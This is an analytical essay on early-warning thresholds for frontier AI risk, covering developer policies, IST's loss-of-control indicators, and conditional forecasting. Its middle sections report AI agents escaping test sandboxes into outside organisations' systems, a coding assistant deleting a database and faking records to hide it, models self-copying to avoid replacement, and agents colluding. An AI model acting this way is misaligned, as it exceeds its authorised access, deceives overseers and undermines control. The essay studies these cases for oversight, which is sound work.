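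The formula is harder to apply to Google, because its alert depends on solved challenges and its critical level depends on expected harm. Without a common scale, nobody outside the company can calculate the gap between the two.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer may get less than six months to respond. Its policy has two levels for cyber abilities, High and Critical, so the first can act as a warning of the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on March 5, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level. Five months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that level, a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human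 help.

The evidence had arrived over a few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because it treats doubt as if the model had crossed the threshold. Weak tests therefore lead to more warnings, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

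### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Google's and OpenAI's alerts both rely on what a model can do. A threshold could instead use the computing power that went into training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, and it is hard to dispute. But as algorithms improve, a model trained with the same computing power can do more, so a fixed limit gradually stops matching the level of ability it was set for. Such a limit is best used to decide which models to test.

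A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but it needs good tests and ignores how many people can use the model. A risk threshold states directly how much harm, or what probability of harm, is too much. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds better founded in principle but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most of their decisions on those capabilities.

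This seems the right order. Google defines its critical cyber threshold as a level of harm and tests for it with hacking challenges, but it has not published a figure for "severe" or a calculation linking the challenge results to that level of harm.

### A proposal for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, tries to make that calculation for several companies at once. Its comparison of their policies shows why outsiders struggle to tell which company is more careful. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google's critical level depends on the harm that would follow, so a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its provisional cyber category, which had no definite threshold.

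The proposal is to translate all such wording into expected harm per year. It builds on the expected-harm models that SaferAI developed, and counts only the harm that AI adds:

additional harm = exposure × sum over attack types of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Exposure depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted users have access, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model. Suppose a model would add $2 billion of damage a year with public access. If exposure is 0.1 for vetted users and 3 for a downloadable model, the damage would be $0.2 billion a year with vetted access and $6 billion with downloads. Under a limit of $1 billion a year, the developer could release the model only to vetted users, much as Google did with Argon. A capability threshold alone doesn't account for this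 difference, because the model would be on the same side of it in all three cases.

The model's main weakness is the imprecise data on cybercrime costs. The paper puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit of $1 billion, the figure in California's and New York's laws on catastrophic AI risk, would be 0.2% of that cost. No one could detect such a small change in crime statistics, so a verdict on whether AI had crossed the limit would depend almost entirely on the model's assumptions. Most of these are the paper's own and are presented as illustrations. The California law also refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the model adds up a year of attacks.

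The paper found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. That result is useful because it identifies the research needed to set a defensible limit. It also means the method works least well for the risk with the greatest potential harm.

The paper treats automated AI research separately. Faster research has no single route to harm but could make many risks worse, including loss of control and concentration of power. The paper proposes measuring AI progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it, rather than estimating damage. According to the paper, this would cover the wording of all three companies' policies. It would also face the same problems that made Anthropic's acceleration threshold so hard to apply, above all the choice of baseline. Google's policy now gives less guidance on that choice. In early 2025, it gave a doubling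 of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of the critical level, but the current version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

### What the policies commit developers to

Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

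A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, with 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance largely by copying one another, but none of them has yet shown how to set thresholds well.

These scores are limited because the graders worked at SaferAI and used criteria based on its own proposal, which asks for numerical tolerances that may not be achievable yet. They also assessed documents, and a company may do more than it promises. But the wording matters, because a warning threshold is partly a promise about what will happen when a model crosses it. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

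Pausing is the most drastic response to a warning. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, METR found in 2025 that 9 of 12 published policies had conditions for halting deployment and 8 had conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its grades therefore partly reflect its own views, but readers can check the changed pledges in the companies' published policies.

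Some of the companies gave competition as the reason. A developer that stops alone loses its lead and may prevent little harm if a less careful rival carries on. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, and Google similarly says in its framework that it expects safeguards to protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

Google's framework also treats the added risk of a release as probably low if other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards. This argument has some force, but it can lead every company to the same bad decision. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models. The first release would add $10 billion of expected damage a year, the second $2 billion and the third $1 billion. If each developer assumes that the other two will release their models, each estimates that its own release would add only $1 billion a year, but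 together the three releases add $13 billion a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for one. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. None of the three companies has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A common threshold could provide the trigger, but the companies would still need a way to check one another's test results.

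## Signs of loss of control: an intelligence-style warning framework

The alerts at Google and OpenAI depend on what a model can do. Another approach is to record what AI systems have done against their operators' wishes. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose such a framework in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which they wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, after four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers and two crisis exercises. They define loss of control as a state, still hypothetical, in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results.

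### Indicators and indications

The method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, US analysts used "indications and warning" to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then looked for evidence of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues likewise separate indicators, which are behaviours that could signal movement towards loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

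They propose seven indicators and describe eleven cases, some of which they count under more than one indicator:

| Indicator | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply | 4 |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | 3 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere | 2 |
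| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or operators | 1 |
| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour through updates and use | 1 |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other outside resources beyond set limits | 0 |

The report's summary states that all seven indicators have appeared in practice, but none of the eleven cases carries the last label. Two of them arguably deserve it. In one experiment, models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to another server. In a pre-release test, GPT-4 hired a human to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out.

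Military analysts know some of the steps that must come before an invasion, because an army can't invade without moving troops and fuel. Nobody knows which steps must come before a loss of control over AI, or whether a system that deceives its users is any closer to one than a system that doesn't.

The indicators also overlap. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this case as deception, self-preservation and scheming. But their definition of self-preservation includes concealing errors, so any lie that hides a mistake counts as both self-preservation and deception, and three labels on one case may describe a single act.

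### The five levels

The framework turns indications into a warning level, much as the UK does for terrorism. There are five levels above a baseline of zero:

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
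| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The assessed level rises as indications spread from laboratories to real use, become more frequent, and appear together. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends instead on whether people can still reverse the situation.

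Counting indicators can suggest a different level than asking about reversibility. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, August 6, 2026) applied the framework to that summer's incidents and placed them all at Level 2. The table compares this with the level that the number of indicators alone would suggest.

| Case | Indicators assigned | Level suggested by their number |
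|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant deletes a database, 2025 | Deception, self-preservation, scheming | 4 |
| OpenAI agents enter another company's systems | Resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 3 |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Resource acquisition | 2 |
| Agent tries to get malicious code into a public project during a UK government test | Resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 4 |

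The wording of Level 4 leaves it unclear whether meeting one of its conditions is enough. If it is, a coding assistant had already brought AI to Level 4 in 2025. If every condition must be met, none of these cases qualifies, because such incidents were not widespread. Operators could still stop their agents, even where they failed to notice what the agents were doing, which supports IST's decision to stay below Level 4. Level 3 still seems to fit better than Level 2, because IST found the same pattern at two developers.

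IST's choice also means that, by its own reading, the summer's events did not change the warning level, even though they were the most serious incidents so far. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied, but several of their research cases already pointed to the same indicators, which is enough for Level 2.

The third condition for Level 3, growing frequency, is hard to judge from report counts. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which cites the Guardian, describes a study that found nearly 700 real cases of agents acting against their users' orders. Reports rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. If agent use tripled over the same months, reports relative to use rose by only about two-thirds. More people may also have been looking for such cases.

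Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave the response to each level for later publications, so an official who accepted a move from Level 2 to Level 3 would not know what to do differently.

### What several indicators add

The framework treats several indicators together as stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on whether they give false alarms at the same time. Suppose there are five independent indicators, each with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a warning requires at least three of them to fire. The false-alarm rate of the rule is:

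10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9%

If the five indicators always fire together, the rate is 10%, the same as for one indicator. Correlation can therefore remove the whole benefit of a counting rule, and it can also distort the apparent influence of inputs in a weighted score.

The next table adds a hit rate of 60% for each indicator and assumes that the event occurs in 1% of periods.

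| Relationship between the five indicators | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.9% | 68% | 45% |
| Two always fire together | 2.8% | 65% | 19% |
| Three always fire together | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| All five always fire together | 10% | 60% | 6% |

If a warning requires three indicators, three linked ones can trigger it by themselves, which makes the rule no better than a single indicator. A builder could prevent this by counting indicators from the same source as one, or by requiring the three to come from different sources.

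Indicators should rise together when the danger is real, but they can also rise together because of a shared error, such as a badly designed test that makes a harmless model appear both deceptive and power-seeking. Indicators can also miss a real danger for the same reason. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test, so a reassuring result from a test-based indicator is hard to interpret.

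The available indications come from few sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. METR found 18 of the 44 in its own tests, and 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about a single model, Mythos Preview. Three came from an OpenAI post and two from anonymous companies.

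If cases from the same source were perfectly correlated, the 44 cases would provide about as much information about how often deception occurs as three or four independent ones. The true figure is probably higher, since METR tested several companies' models. But the catalogue partly measures how much developers disclose. Anthropic accounts for nearly half the cases because its system cards describe such behaviour in detail, and a developer that published nothing would add none.

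The incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) assessed in August are also closely related. Two of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were involved in both their developers' incidents and the one reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). All the incidents happened during hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. IST asks whether incidents at two laboratories mean that both have crossed the same capability threshold. That is possible, but similar tests might also produce similar failures.

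Test conditions strongly affect how often an indicator is triggered. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The two counts cover different behaviour, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded, so most of them are repeated observations of one model.

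Separate runs may not be independent either. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages and adopted one another's goals. Counting each of those runs as a separate indication would exaggerate the evidence.

### What was on record before July 2026

The incidents offer a rare chance to test a framework published beforehand. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a hacking test had left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. OpenAI's agents broke through technical barriers, whereas Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.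 IST counts both companies' incidents as unauthorised resource acquisition, although OpenAI's calls mainly for changes in training and Anthropic's for better checks on test environments.

As with the warning scores for currency crises and sepsis, a fair test uses only what people knew before the event. By that standard, the list of indicators did quite well. For unauthorised resource acquisition, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had advised looking for unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. They had also warned that one-off tests would not be enough and called for continuous monitoring. Both recommendations suited the incidents that followed. But the seven indicators are broad enough to cover most kinds of misbehaviour, so at least one would probably have matched whatever happened.

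The documented cases were less useful. In February, unauthorised resource acquisition was the only indicator without a labelled case, though IST later found it in every incident. METR's catalogue included agents that knowingly exceeded their tasks, but none that had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence.

The closest thing to a public forecast came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After examining internal models at four companies, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. METR was right about the direction, though its report concerned a somewhat different event and gave no date.

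Some security experts later said that the escapes should not have surprised anyone. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), the head of the security company Horizon3.ai recalls a prototype that left its test network in 2019. People who remember such a case are more likely to mention it after a famous incident, so these interviews are weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the July escapes. They also suggest that escapes can happen for years without a catastrophe. If so, a single escape is weak evidence of how close a catastrophe is.

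Before July, then, an outsider could have known what kind of incident to look for, but not where or when it would happen. That was enough to justify checking how well test environments were isolated, but not stopping any particular test.

### What the developers could have seen

OpenAI had much more specific evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail on July 4, and the agents first entered an outside organisation's systems on July 9.

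The three signs therefore came about six weeks, twelve days and five days before the first intrusion. Pausing a test takes hours, so there was enough time to do it. But the managers who handled the failure in July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. They removed the agents' access, had the service rebuilt and let testing resume. All three signs came from related activity, so together they would have confirmed that something was continuing, but not how dangerous it was.

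Applying IST's levels in May would not have helped, because the agents were in training and the evidence was confined to a research environment, which corresponds to Level 1, or "low". The scale rates behaviour in a laboratory as less serious than behaviour in real use, which makes sense only if the laboratory is sealed. In July the danger came from inside the tests. A better scale would account for what an agent could reach, as well as whether it was in a test.

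To judge the staff who let the test continue on June 27 without relying on hindsight, one would need to know how many similar alerts had proved harmless. Even if only one in 100 had led to an intrusion, pausing would have been worthwhile as long as the delay did less than 1% as much harm as an intrusion. Delaying one test is a minor disruption, while this incident led OpenAI to delay its largest planned training run, so a pause was probably justified even if the alert was very likely false.

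OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when a pause causes little disruption.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too optimistic. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident that informed them. A better test would use different incidents and also count false alarms.

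Anthropic had no comparable warning, even though its first incidents happened in April. Nobody noticed them until the company reviewed its records in July, and the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed either. IST's definition requires an indication to be documented, so an undiscovered incident cannot raise the level.

Developers may also keep the incidents they find to themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those that stay within their own systems (reported by the US think tank CNAS, 2026). IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* concludes that even this incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws, including California's and New York's. People who apply the framework from outside will therefore tend to learn of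 the early indications late. In this case, the first public sign was Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, a week after the agents first entered an outside organisation's systems.

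## Choosing indicators by what experts would learn from them: causal maps and conditional forecasts

The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, but does not rank them by how much they would reveal about the risk. Nobody can rank them from past cases, because there has been no loss of control to study. Researchers have tried two ways of choosing indicators without such cases. One is to map which advances in AI depend on which others, and the other is to ask forecasters how much a given event would change their estimate of the risk.

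### Mapping the milestones

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a method for identifying early warning signs, which it calls canaries. The method starts with an event that people want warning of, such as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that paid work requires. Researchers then ask experts what stands in the way. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the weaknesses of the methods they use every day, rather than asking them to list the steps towards such an AI, which is outside their expertise. Overcoming each weakness becomes a milestone.

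Next, the experts connect the milestones in a causal graph, where an arrow from X to Y means that progress on X allows progress on Y. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Finally, they pick out the canaries, which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks that later milestones cannot bypass.

As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews that Cremer had held with 25 experts, in fields from computer science to neuroscience, about the limits of current methods. They drew the arrows themselves, so the graph shows the kind of result to expect and not what the 25 experts believe. It gave them three candidates:

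- Representations that split an input into separate features and let a model treat them as variables. Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory may all depend on these.
- Flexible memory, which a model may need in order to keep learning and to revise old interpretations when new data arrive.
- The ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as numbers or intentions. This may be necessary for reasoning about causes.

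They also sketch a map for election manipulation. People who run online influence campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing. This version seems more practical because it starts from a definite harm and people who know what limits it.

A weakness of counting arrows is that the count depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones. Four abilities depend on the representations in the list above. Splitting one of them, mathematical reasoning, into arithmetic, algebra and proof would raise the count to six, though nothing about AI would have changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect revisions of this kind as researchers understand the milestones better.

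A graph of this kind also doesn't show how surprising each advance would be. An advance that everyone expects next year can make ten others possible and still not change anyone's view of the risk when it arrives. Someone also has to decide which test result would count as reaching a milestone, which is hard for something like flexible memory.

The map could speed up the advances it warns of, because researchers could also use it as a research plan. Cremer and Whittlestone think this risk is worth taking so that the public can debate those advances early. They would also rather monitor some harmless milestones than miss an important one, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. But a canary helps only if it appears early enough before the advances that follow, and their graph has no timescale.

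### How far an event would move the forecast

Conditional forecasts do take surprise into account. A forecaster estimates the current risk of a catastrophe, the probability p of some earlier event, and what the risk would be if that event did or did not occur. The value of information is how far the forecast should move, on average, once the forecaster learns whether the event occurred. One version uses the squared change:

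value = p × (risk if it occurs − current risk)² + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not − current risk)²

Suppose the current risk is 5%. Indicator A has a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the risk would rise to 13%, and if it doesn't, the risk would fall to 3%. Indicator B has only a 1% chance of occurring, but it would raise the risk to 50%. Its absence would lower the risk to about 4.5%.

A: 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016

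B: 0.01 × 0.45² + 0.99 × 0.0045² = 0.0020

B ranks higher than A even though B will almost certainly not happen. B would raise the risk by 45 percentage points and A by only 8, so after squaring, B's rise counts about 32 times as much. A is only 20 times as likely as B, which is too little to offset that.

Learning with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen has the highest possible value, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A's value is 3.4% of this maximum, and B's is 4.3%. These shares are first-order effects, as in the worked example with correlated inputs, except that the outcome here is binary.

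The ranking depends on the measure, however. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose studies are the main test of this approach, uses a logarithmic measure of uncertainty (Kullback–Leibler divergence). On that measure, a rise to 50% counts only about 17 times as much as a rise to 13%, so A ranks first.

Neither measure reflects what anyone would do with the information. Suppose a response would fully prevent the catastrophe and costs 10% of the damage the catastrophe would cause, so it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%. With A, there is a 20% chance of finding that the response's expected benefit exceeds its cost by 3% of the damage, so A is worth 0.6% of the damage.

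| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change, share of maximum | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Logarithmic measure, share of maximum | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Value if the response costs 10% of the damage | 0.6% of damage | 0.4% of damage |
| Value if the response costs 20% of the damage | 0 | 0.3% of damage |

A common sign is therefore more useful for deciding on minor measures, such as extra testing. A is useless for deciding on a measure as drastic as halting development, because even a 13% risk would not justify it.

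### What the forecasters found informative

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the institute's attempt to find such indicators. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the probability that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. These participants judged the final outcome directly, whereas SaferAI's experts had judged how a benchmark score would change one factor in a chain.

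The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each and then about 20 minutes on each of the 13 that the team kept. Eleven experts answered random subsets of the questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

The table gives the share of each group's uncertainty that knowing the answer would remove, on the logarithmic measure.

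| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does not reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| A developer shuts down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
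| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| High AI investment, with alignment very difficult and little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The 3.6% figure for the second event comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That one event therefore accounted for half of their total risk estimate. The event is a real example of a rare but decisive sign, and it ranked high even on the logarithmic measure. For the other seven forecasters, the figure corresponding to the 3.6% averaged only about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer because, in such a small group, it may represent a view that many other people hold. The order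 in the table is weak evidence in any case, because no difference between two questions was statistically significant.

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Without the one extreme answer, the ratio would be about six.

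The comparison favours the interviews, though. Most of the 13 questions had passed a filter that used quick ratings, partly from the same eight people, while the platform questions only had to be popular. McCaslin and colleagues had collected 265 platform questions, and a fairer test would have put all of them through the same filter. The result shows that searching for informative questions is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the search requires 24 interviews.

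### A question that has probably come true

In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the top indicators to public forecasts. Most of the questions run until 2030 or later, but some can resolve earlier if the event happens.

One event that has probably already happened involves deceptive AI. The superforecasters gave it a 32% chance by 2030 and the experts 66%. The full conditions are met if a leading developer publicly reports that one of its most advanced models behaved deceptively. Anthropic's system cards, a main source for METR's catalogue of agent incidents, describe such behaviour.

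The expert who proposed the question was thinking of a more alarming case, in which an AI system in real use does something harmful or deceptive and an investigation finds that the behavior was not a mistake. Under the final wording, a report about a laboratory test also counts. Turning a vague fear into a precise question can therefore produce an indicator that gives a warning when the feared event has not happened.

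This case also allows an early test of the method. On average, the superforecasters expected the risk to be about three times as high if the question resolved "yes". McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new forecasts as questions resolve from 2030, but they could ask about this one now.

The question about power-seeking is less clear. It requires a developer to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million, after the system does something such as hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but halting a test may not count as disabling the AI system.

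### Indicators on which experts disagree

The two groups sometimes disagreed about whether an indicator meant more risk or less. If no capable and aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of the risk by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The superforecasters may have assumed that such a world would probably have no very capable AI. A designer who included this indicator in a composite would have to decide whether it should raise or lower the risk score.

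Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied such differences directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In 2023 they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

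The participants looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The institute calls the expected reduction in disagreement the value of discrimination. An invented example, in percentage points for simplicity, shows where it comes from:

| | Sceptic | Concerned expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk | 1% | 21% | 20 points |
| Probability of the indicator | 10% | 50% | |
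| Risk if it occurs | 5.5% | 26% | 20.5 points |
| Risk if it does not occur | 0.5% | 16% | 15.5 points |

If we use 25% as a compromise probability for the indicator, the expected gap is 0.25 × 20.5 + 0.75 × 15.5 = 16.75 points. If both people had given the indicator the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 20 points, unless some result made the sceptic more worried than the other person. An indicator mainly reduces disagreement when people expect different results from it, because one of them will be surprised.

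One of the best questions in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. But the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned forecaster only from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

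Most of the other informative questions mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking. Progress in many AI capabilities would not have changed either side's views much, which is a problem for composites built largely from capability benchmarks. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Using those changes as an input would be circular, much like using antibiotic orders in the sepsis model.

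The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's tree of events and filling in one's own probabilities. If the two people then reach similar totals, their disagreement is probably about which events to consider. If the totals still differ, they disagree about how likely those events are or what the events would mean.

### Wrong beliefs, blind spots and overlap

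All these rankings assume that people know how they would respond to evidence. Between mid-2023 and spring 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their estimates of the risk about fourfold, perhaps because of events in those months or because they had thought through more scenarios. According to the group's own forecasts, few of the indicators would have changed their estimates that much.

Many participants also gave inconsistent answers at first. Someone who puts the risk at 5% cannot also believe that an event is 20% likely and would raise the risk to 30%, because 20% of 30% is already 6%. The survey software asked people to correct such answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The value of a rare sign is especially sensitive to errors in its estimated probability. If B's probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, B's value would fall to about an eighth of A's, and few people can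 reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, makes the broader objection that a single probability may be the wrong tool, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. CSET compares this to a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, where the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. Forecasters could give ranges in the same way. If A might raise the risk to anything from 9% to 17%, its value would lie between 0.0004 and 0.0036, and there would be no good reason to rank it below B.

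Cremer and Whittlestone answer doubts about accuracy by arguing that the realistic alternative is individual experts' unstructured guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often. This is a fair defence of using expert judgement to decide what to monitor, but a weaker defence of using the resulting numbers as nominal weights. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on their own ratings.

Structured methods do not remove blind spots that all the experts share. The institute found its experts through its funder and its own networks, and only one of the 21 put the risk below 1%. Forecasters can share blind spots too. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament. Superforecasters in the earlier tournament had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. Asking more people of the same kind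 would not help. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend including developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition, who may make different mistakes.

Two highly rated questions may also carry the same information. If another indicator always occurred together with A, each would have a value of 0.0016, and the two together would still have a value of only 0.0016. A builder can avoid counting the same information twice by choosing the most valuable question first, then estimating how much each of the others would add once the answer to the first is known.

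McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of outcomes for four top questions. The estimated risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events occurred and 0.3 times if none did. Multiplying the average increases for the four separate events would give a factor of about 1,400 and a risk far above 100%. Part of that difference comes from how the two surveys averaged the answers, but separate ratings still cannot simply be combined.

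The 16 answers form a composite indicator, since they give a risk for every combination without weights or an assumption of independence. More questions would take much more work, because ten would require answers for 1,024 combinations.
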